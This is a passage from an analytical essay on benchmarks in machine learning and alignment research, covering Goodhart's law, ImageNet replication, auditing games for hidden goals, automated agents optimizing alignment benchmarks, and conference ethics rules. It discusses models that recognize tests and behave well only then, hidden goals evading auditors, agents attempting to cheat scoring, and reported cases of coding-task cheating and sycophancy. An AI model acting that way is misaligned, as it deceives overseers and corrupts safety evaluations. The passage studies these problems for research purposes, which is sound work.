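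This can happen even if nobody sees the test answers. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses. By luck, about half will score slightly above 50 percent. If the contestant keeps only those sets and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined entry will score about 57 percent. On new questions it would score about 50 percent, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

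But Goodhart's law describes a risk, not a certainty. Marks notes that researchers could game perplexity but seldom do. One likely reason is that a model that only appeared to predict text better would soon disappoint people who used it for other things. Gaming should therefore be most harmful where it is easier than real improvement and nothing else exposes the difference.

The success rate in auditing games could be misleading even if nobody cheats. The main test model learned its hidden goal partly from documents that describe the goal almost outright, so an auditor who finds one of them immediately understands most of the problem. A tool that is good at finding such documents would raise the success rate, but it would be far less useful against a model that learned the same goal another way.

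### Why rankings can outlast scores

Image recognition seems like a field that Goodhart's law should have ruined, since researchers tested their models on the same public images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building new test sets. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave the same kind of labeling task to paid online workers. They then tested a wide range of existing models on the new images. These are some of the results:

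| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse, but their order hardly changed. A simple formula predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

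Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, since they came after more rounds of adjustment. Instead they tended to lose the least. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the old scores by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

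The order was less stable near the top. PNASNet fell from first place to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, although their scores were too close to tell apart. The experiment supports trusting large differences between models, but leaderboards draw attention to the small ones at the top.

Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks, arguing in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that their real contribution to science is rankings, because scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another. Researchers tested whether rankings carry over by using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

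Hardt doubts that language model benchmarks will hold up as well, for reasons that are at least as serious for alignment. One language model may beat another just because it has seen more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. In safety testing, this would often defeat the purpose, because practice could change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

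Many newer benchmarks combine different tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can change the order of the strongest. Models used as judges also tend to favor their own outputs. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Guiding research and certifying safety

Part of the disagreement about benchmarks comes from people using the same number for different decisions. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that guide research from those that certify a system as ready for use. A benchmark can guide research even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as it points in the right direction. Certification requires scores that are meaningful in absolute terms, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous to release.

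Mistakes also affect different people. A team guided by a misleading measure usually wastes its own time. If a certificate is wrong, the consequences fall on users, who had no say in the test. Koyejo adds that a company can try out a product before committing to it, while a regulator often has to decide on the evidence beforehand, when companies are already working to pass whatever test the rules require.

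Marks's metric compares auditing tools, but in alignment such a metric can easily become part of the case that a model is safe to release. Marks says that good results for a tool would probably persuade colleagues to use it for auditing future models before release. The actual detection rate would then matter, because even the best tool available could miss many hidden problems. Suppose that one new model in five has a hidden problem and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90 percent of hidden problems, a model that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of having one. If it catches 90 percent of planted problems but only 30 percent of natural ones, the chance is about 15 percent.

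Koyejo treats the rebuilt ImageNet test as proof that a benchmark can guide research well, and says that this has to be shown for each benchmark. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which Koyejo co-wrote, argues that it hasn't yet been shown for alignment benchmarks. Decades of use gave researchers reason to believe that better scores on capability benchmarks accompanied real progress. Alignment benchmarks have no comparable record, and people still disagree about what would count as success in alignment.

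They also worry that researchers will abandon promising ideas that look weak on current tests. In the late 1990s, neural networks seemed to perform worse than support vector machines, a rival method, and most researchers moved on. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Benchmarks helped the field recognize their value, but only because a few researchers had continued the work. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make, so the size of this loss is unknown.

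Their contrast between capability and alignment is overstated when applied to Marks's proposal. There is a definite answer to whether an auditor found a planted goal, just as there is to whether a photo shows a bird. People have to debate which goals are harmful, but they can test whether a tool uncovers a model's hidden goal before they settle that debate. The proposal's weak point is that success with planted goals may not predict success with natural ones.

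### Who chooses the number

Marks hopes that a shared metric would reduce the influence of a few leading figures, but it might just transfer that influence to whoever builds the tests. In *The Benchmark Trap* (August 2026), Branford and Kraft argue that the makers of a popular benchmark effectively decide which work counts as progress. Other researchers can compete, but they have little say over the rules, and refusing to take part can damage their careers. Branford and Kraft think most people involved are trying to build good tests, and that the harm comes from many reasonable choices that together favor wealthy laboratories.

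One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build it, and neither disclosed this until after OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

Branford and Kraft support their philosophical argument with cases, but they don't measure how much benchmarks have narrowed research. Still, Marks's proposal was open to the same concern from the start. The one high-quality test model came from Anthropic, which also trains the kind of models that auditors would examine, and outsiders had no public copy of it. Whoever chooses the problems planted in a test model decides which dangers auditing tools are built to find.

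A metric might not end deference anyway. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. Almost all distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. Even with these rankings available, seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people when choosing a model. The three language researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the best published scores, while those in human-computer interaction and computer systems reported none. The sample is tiny, and choosing a model is different from choosing a research problem.

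Companies can also choose which numbers to publicize. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a measure of coding.

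None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias, which shows that companies weren't competing for customers on safety scores. The developers may still have run such tests, because companies usually report them in technical documents called model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out.

GPQA Diamond, a science exam, was designed for research on scalable oversight, but it became the second most popular benchmark in the announcements, where developers use high scores to advertise their models' capabilities. A public leaderboard for auditing tools could also become a form of advertising if companies began to present a clean audit as proof of safety.

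### When the model can recognize the test

The rankings of image classifiers held up under favorable conditions, and auditing games meet only some of them.

| Condition | Image classifiers | Audits of planted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases resemble real ones | New images came from the same source as the old | Uncertain, because researchers create the problem artificially |
| Faults in the test affect all entrants about equally | Harder images lowered every score by a similar amount | Unknown, because some tools may depend on how the problem was planted |
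| Later use exposes mistakes | Users can see a wrong label | Users may notice flattery but not a well-hidden goal |
| The tested model can't react to the test | A classifier has no reason to behave differently | A capable model may notice the audit and hide |

A model that recognizes tests is a serious problem for any metric based on its behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of real cases, recognizes a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Its measured rate of misbehavior is m × (1 − r).

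| Model | Misbehaves in real use | Recognizes a test | Measured misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Y | 20% | 90% | 2% |

Model Y is twice as bad in practice but looks four times better. Harder images lowered all the classifiers' scores together, but recognizing tests lowers measured misbehavior most for the models that are best at it, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores. Goodhart's law also applies. If a new training method raised model X's recognition rate from 20 to 60 percent, its measured misbehavior would fall by half with no change in real use, and developers who select methods by this score would adopt it.

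Marks's metric avoids part of this problem because it scores the auditor rather than the audited model, and the game requires a test model that tries to hide. But another commenter on Marks's essay warns that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often succeed just by questioning and provoking them. The commenter doesn't expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. Questioning might beat a tool that examines a model's internal workings when the test model hides badly, but do worse than the tool when the model hides well. A ranking based on today's test models would then lead researchers to pursue the wrong methods.

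Marks also worries about tools that work only on planted problems, and suggests testing auditors on problems that arose naturally. An agent could examine Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on coding tasks, or a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. This would be a valuable check, but the answer key would contain only problems people had noticed, so it would list as clean a model that had hidden something from its users.

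Researchers could at least repeat the ImageNet experiment for auditing tools. Separate teams would build new test models, plant different problems by different methods, and see whether the tools still rank in the same order. Someone who worked on the original test model estimates that it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Ten new models would therefore take one person roughly 15 to 30 months, which a large laboratory or funder could pay for. If the order held, researchers would have some reason to trust the metric as a guide for research. They still wouldn't know whether the order holds for a model that hides its problems better than any they know how to build.

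## Automated researchers that optimize alignment benchmarks

Marks would have AI auditors compete on a success rate. A team working with Anthropic has gone further and had AI agents do alignment research, with benchmark scores as the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Three to five benchmarks define each failure, and the agents look for training methods that raise a model's scores on them.

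The experiment, which came out of Anthropic's fellows program, is a good place to look for machine learning's values because its designers had to turn their idea of good research into code. The agents worked under fixed rules that anyone can read, whereas human researchers can have private reasons for preferring a method and reviewers can bend their criteria.

### How the loop works

1. Four "librarian" agents search the web and write a shared survey of published methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one.
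2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a briefing. The briefing names the failure, the benchmarks and the target model's current scores, but contains no test questions.
3. Each agent chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results. The paper needs an abstract, a motivation and at least five references.
4. Monitoring models check the paper against the code. They reject methods that use benchmark data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
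5. The agent trains the target model, a small open model, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model. The result and the code go to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents can read.
7. The agent starts again, keeping only its notes. The team stops after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores level off.

For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

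closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the target model's score before the agent trains it. The program then combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions together and takes the nth root. Here is an invented example with three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Baseline | New score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 |
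| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2 |

The product is 0.05 and its cube root is about 0.37, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.40. If benchmark C had not moved, the ordinary average would still be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others. This makes the geometric mean more demanding than the plain averages common in machine learning. Within each benchmark, however, a trivial failure can still count as much as a grave one.

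The program also tests general capability with samples from MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and IFEval (instruction following). It disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse than the original on any of them.

### What the agents achieved

| Failure | Behavior tested | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
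| Deception | stating what the model "knows" to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | letting a person's group affect the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | 41% |
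| Hallucination | claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | confident answers without knowledge | 39% |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the team applied its selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of cases, but none of the reported methods came from those cases.

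The team then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios, converses with the target and grades its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The new methods did better than the baseline in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For prompt injection, the Petri score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 percent of the way to the safest possible score. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, even though the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks.

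Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. They tested only four methods per failure, so this may not hold generally. If it does, progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top mostly improved the benchmark scores themselves, as Goodhart's law would predict.

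For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The best human ideas closed 12 percent of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 26 percent for the agents, and 10 percent on jailbreaks, compared with 67 percent for the agents.

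Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a plan that they never got to test or revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward. If 150 methods all truly closed 40 percent of the gap and random error typically shifted a measurement by five points, the highest score would be about 53 percent by luck alone.

The formula made things harder still for people with one attempt, because a plan scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unchanged. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could change something and try again. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The contest is good evidence that many attempts beat one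 careful plan on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas.

### Four familiar values in one design

Performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty, which Birhane and colleagues found near the top of machine learning's priorities, all have a place in the experiment.

The whole loop is built to improve performance, but the agents try to improve a safety score, and capability is only a constraint. The constraint is loose, because with 200 to 300 test items per benchmark, the check catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with the fixes for all ten alignment failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce ten drops out of ten only about once in a thousand experiments. Anthropic's summary of the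 work describes fixes that improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, more accurately describes them as "largely preserving general capability".

The team treated generalization more carefully than most of the papers Birhane and colleagues read. To test what happens without a variety of benchmarks, they let agents optimize a single prompt injection benchmark. The winner closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0 percent on a second and −11.9 percent on a third, where it made the model worse. Three larger runs on jailbreaks, each with one scored benchmark, gave similar results, with almost no average change on the benchmarks the agents hadn't optimized.

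The main experiment tests only a limited kind of generalization. The unseen benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the others, so a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure did not also have to stop it from lying on instruction. For power seeking, the unseen test consisted of other games from a collection the agents were already optimizing. Success shows that a method doesn't depend on particular questions, but not that the model has become less deceptive or power-seeking in general.

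A cost comparison supports the case for efficiency. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, while one researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200. The $128 excludes the graphics processors and the work of choosing and checking benchmarks.

A project can also use a lot of compute even when its methods need little. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes about 75 processor-hours. In a later part of the study, for each of two larger models, twelve agents with eight processors each worked for a week on a slightly different set of ten failures at once, which took about 16,000 processor-hours per model.

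Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The company calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the agent chose its solution using the same score as the comparison, and production training also serves many other purposes. The result suggests that a small dataset can substantially reduce ten known failures, but it doesn't show that the rest of the production training is unnecessary.

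Novelty plays the smallest role. The main leaderboard doesn't reward it, and the agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95 percent belonged to one family. The team then ran two more experiments in which a model judge approved only methods it rated sufficiently surprising given earlier work. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. In the Petri audit, the more novel method was much safer than the earlier winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the original model.

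Chen and colleagues told the judge to score the training mechanism and ignore novelty of application. An old method applied to a neglected problem therefore gets no credit for being new, as in the papers Birhane and colleagues annotated for their 2022 study.

These parallels show machine learning's tools being used in alignment research, including the same capability tests. The designers chose these tools openly, so explaining their presence doesn't require a theory about reviewers or careers. The experiment can't settle whether designers with another background would have chosen differently. It also differs from the older pattern in one respect, because the stated purpose of every run is to reduce a named harm.

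### Choosing problems by whether they can be scored

Chen and colleagues chose the failures and benchmarks themselves and left the methods to the agents. They looked for widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. Each benchmark had to run in about 30 minutes and have at least 25 separately scored items. The target model's baseline score had to be between 0.05 and 0.9, to leave room for improvement. For each failure, the team picked the qualifying model with the most room to improve.

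Each rule makes sense for an experiment that has to detect progress quickly, but together they exclude rare failures. A baseline of 0.9 or less means the model loses at least a tenth of the available score. A model that helped one user in a thousand build a weapon would score 0.999 on a simple pass-or-fail test, and the baseline rule would exclude that test as nearly solved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They also expect harder failures to appear only during tasks lasting days, so alignment may progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

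An earlier project by some of the same researchers was more explicit about choosing a problem for its score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. They call it "outcome-gradable", unlike most of today's alignment research, because a single number measures success:

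performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 79.4 percent has recovered 0.97 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences, in five days and for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

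The methods carried over less well than one would expect from that number. The team tried two of them on math and coding, and one worked on both while the other worked only on math. A third, tried on a production model, gained half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, the influence that Branford and Kraft attribute to benchmark makers will grow, because the agents will develop whatever methods score well on the benchmarks.

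Some of what those people decide has little to do with science. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 58 percent of the gap on self-harm and 43 percent on help with dangerous tasks. The official winner closed 13 and 9 percent. The evaluation rejected the higher-scoring submission under a rule that a trained model must not refuse significantly more harmless requests than the original model did. Chen and colleagues had good reason for such a rule, because refusing everything is the easiest way to look safe. But the original model's refusal rate is an arbitrary limit. A service for distressed teenagers might accept more needless refusals in return for fewer dangerous answers, and leaderboard scores can't settle whether it should.

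The choice of benchmarks also determines who counts as harmed. The social bias tests cover gender and race in texts such as reference letters and professional biographies, so a method could get a perfect score without affecting how a model writes about disabled people. The short papers that agents write also have no required section on who might be affected. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain every gap. Anthropic lists political bias among the things the experiment left out, but five months earlier *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduces it.

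### The hard part that has no score

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that nobody knows how to grade the most important judgments in alignment. They focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test result implies about behavior in real use, or combining many results into a single estimate of whether the next model is safe.

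An invented example shows how the second can go wrong. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of hiding a dangerous goal before testing, and then passes ten tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 9 percent. Someone who overlooked that possibility would be far too confident, even though no individual result is wrong. Later experience exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they might come to light only after a dangerous system is released.

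Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make these errors harder to find, because agents produce more research than people can review, copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, and training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Their argument is mostly theoretical and concerns systems that do much more of the research than those in either experiment. But the ten results in the table above already share a research agent, a training budget and a formula, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the approach works.

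Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing their problem. They write that in their setting "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised paper drops "objective" and refers to evaluations specified in advance, which is a fairer description. People chose those benchmarks after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, so the results still depend on human judgment from earlier in the process.

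### Why measurable failures are a reasonable start

Sycophancy, invented facts and leaked personal information already affect people who use chatbots. A method that closes even a quarter of the gap on one of these problems is worth using before anyone can measure deeper ones. Bad methods are also easier to catch here than elsewhere, because they usually fail on benchmarks they weren't built for. A task with a fairly clear answer is also a sensible place for people to practice supervising automated researchers.

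Wen and colleagues also argue that handing well-specified problems to agents should free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier ones that need human judgment. They hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems that have no score.

The argument about time depends on what people do with the hours they save. A laboratory could spend them on the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe, or on more benchmarks and larger runs, which show measurable improvement within days. Neither experiment tracked how its researchers used the time. A laboratory could test the claim by recording how much time its staff spent on hard-to-score work before and after it adopted such agents.

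Researchers can also make more problems measurable. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, and a model that predicts which failures the next generation of systems will have. Either would help with failures too new to have a benchmark. Existing techniques are enough to test for bias against a group that current tests ignore, but someone has to decide to build the test and include it in the score.

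## Whether rules and benchmark design can change what research rewards

Conferences, benchmark makers and funders all help decide what researchers are rewarded for, and any of them could change what they reward. NeurIPS tried this in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement about the work's possible good and bad consequences for society.

Supporters of the NeurIPS impact statement hoped that having to write about harm would make authors think about it and lead some to look for ways to prevent it. The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it didn't apply to them. NeurIPS said that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although it could reject one on ethical grounds. In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked whether authors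 had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, which they could do anywhere in the paper.

### What authors wrote about harm

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. Around 10 percent of papers opted out, ranging from 1 percent of those on the social aspects of machine learning to 25 percent of those on theory. Three quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though it was optional for them. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analyzing such issues.

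About 80 percent of the statements contain "negative" or a synonym, while only two of the 100 earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read mention possible harm. Counting words is crude, but that can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The rule changed stated values within a year, at least in the section where authors had to state them.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and recorded the themes in each. These were among the most common:

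| Theme | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalizability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs | 6% |

When NeurIPS asked authors to write about their work's impact on society, many appealed to machine learning's usual values. Some connected efficiency to a social benefit, such as lower energy use, while others treated it as good in itself. About 64 percent of the statements mention who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 24 percent indicate who should act to prevent harm. One researcher did most of the coding, and the study gives no measure of agreement between coders, so small differences between themes don't mean much.

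The statements also came too late to influence most of the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were well under way. They cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement. An author who discovers a serious risk the week before the deadline can describe it but can't easily switch projects.

### Whether the checklist became a form to fill in

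Authors have a strong reason to complete the NeurIPS checklist but little reason to answer it well. According to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), organizers reject any paper without a checklist before review, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Recent answers vary a lot. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) justifies its answer only by saying that it sees no negative societal impact. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "no" and explains that it briefly discusses a benefit but no negative impacts. *MLE Agents* (2026), on AI agents that do engineering work for recommendation systems, also answers "no", but then lists risks that the paper doesn't discuss in any detail, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users. The researchers had evidently thought about harm, but the rules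 didn't require them to discuss it in the paper.

A few examples can't show what most authors do. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) provides a count for a different conference, EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference that published the checklists of its accepted papers. One checklist question is whether authors discussed any potential risks of their work, and 53 percent of authors dismissed it. Authors seem to have answered "no" for only 223 of the 1,809 papers in the main program, so most of the other dismissals were presumably "not applicable". About one in six of those who answered "no" left the explanation blank.

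Jinnath and Zhao also classed 44.9 percent of all the explanations for "no" answers as inadequate because they were empty or had ten words or fewer. This rule is too harsh, since "we used only public data" may be all a reader needs to know. A "yes" can also be misleading, as when some authors said they had discussed risks but pointed to a section on technical limitations that never mentions anyone outside the project. So at most 47 percent of papers at this conference discuss risks, and the true share is probably lower. That would still be far more than in the papers Birhane and colleagues read, although the two samples come from different fields.

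A specific question can work better. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that relied on crowdsourcing, which usually means paying online workers for small tasks such as labeling images. In 2020, 12 percent of these papers disclosed what the workers were paid. The 2021 checklist asked about payment, and the share rose to 54 percent. At ICLR, a similar conference that asked for fewer disclosures, the share in 2021 was 13 percent. The NeurIPS checklist also asked about review by an ethics board, but the share of papers disclosing this rose only from 18 to 19 percent. One likely reason is that authors can look up what they paid after a study ends, but they can't get ethics approval for it then.

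*Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why one form works unevenly. It separates research integrity, harm done during the research, and the later consequences of publishing it, and argues that different mechanisms suit each. Honest error bars are a matter of integrity, for example, and underpaying the people who label data is a harm done during research. Reviewers can check both against facts about the study, but they can't check a prediction about how other people will use a method in five years, so a weak answer can pass review.

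ICML still has a separate impact statement. Its research ethics rules ask authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and to discuss them thoughtfully. But ICML has also offered a ready-made text that authors can paste in within seconds. The text, reproduced in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), states that the paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences, none of which the authors feel they must single out. By contrast, ICML tells authors in its 2026 instructions that reproducible results and available code will count in decisions.

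### After an ethics flag

Ethics review puts more pressure on authors than a form does, because a reviewer can object to a particular paper before the conference accepts it. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether such objections change the research. They studied ICLR submissions because the conference publishes reviews even for rejected papers. ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review between 2022 and 2026, and the yearly number grew from 107 to 1,100. The team searched for later versions of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found 446.

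In 217 of these, the authors changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76, or 17 percent, changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety evaluation. The team also read 25 full review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

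Authors may ignore technical criticism just as often as ethics flags once a paper is rejected, so it isn't clear that 17 percent is low. One of the three researchers who agreed to an interview had left the methods and results essentially unchanged and compared peer review to a coin flip. Some flags are also mistaken, and in six of the 25 histories the authors were already following the practice in question. The study leaves out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, where review might have mattered most. To judge whether authors take ethics less seriously than other criticism, someone would have to track technical objections through the same 446 papers.

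Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper elsewhere, and that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data. Early review could change the research itself, but it would add work and delay for everyone, and a cautious panel might block useful studies of dangerous behavior. Disclosing old flags could also turn one reviewer's mistake into a lasting penalty. The proposal tries to limit this by letting authors dispute a flag and having an independent reviewer assess it.

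So far, publication rules have mostly changed the values that papers state. They have also changed some research procedures, but have had little visible effect on which papers are accepted. The rules already apply to alignment papers at these conferences. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, answers the NeurIPS question by citing uses of its method for monitoring models and reducing harmful compliance. The rules don't apply to work that appears only on forums. A general question about harm probably adds little for alignment researchers, since many of them already begin with one. Judging by the result on payment, a narrower question would have more effect, such as how strongly a paper's safety score correlates with general capability. Authors could calculate the answer before submitting, and reviewers could check it.

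### Ten recommendations for safety benchmarks

Benchmark makers can change operationalizations directly. After finding that most safety benchmarks use pass rates on known risks, Yu and colleagues made ten recommendations, which fall into three groups:

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cover more risks | State which risks the benchmark leaves out. Search for new ones with open-ended methods. Include known machine learning failures, such as poor results on unfamiliar data. |
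| Measure risk, not only failure | Adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request. Base severity grades on an established framework. Report uncertainty. |
| Connect scores to the world | Define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects. Record the exact versions of models and graders. Use data from real conversations. Revise the benchmark with help from affected people. |

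For example, their benchmark on adolescent mental health uses severity levels from a clinical assessment tool, and experts helped convert levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose that model A responds badly in five scenarios at level 1, and model B responds equally badly in one scenario at level 3. By a plain count, A is five times worse. With the experts' weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1, so B is twice as bad. If the team had used the level numbers as weights, A would score 5 and B would score 3, so A would again look worse. Choosing severity weights is as much a value judgment as ignoring severity, but readers can see the weights and argue about them.

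Yu and colleagues also suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering. If a model fails 0.5 percent of the time on a test, a cautious developer might plan for 2 percent in real use. They would treat the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real one. That is too simple, since a model may fail less often on ordinary requests than on difficult test prompts. Setting a sensible margin would require data from real use.

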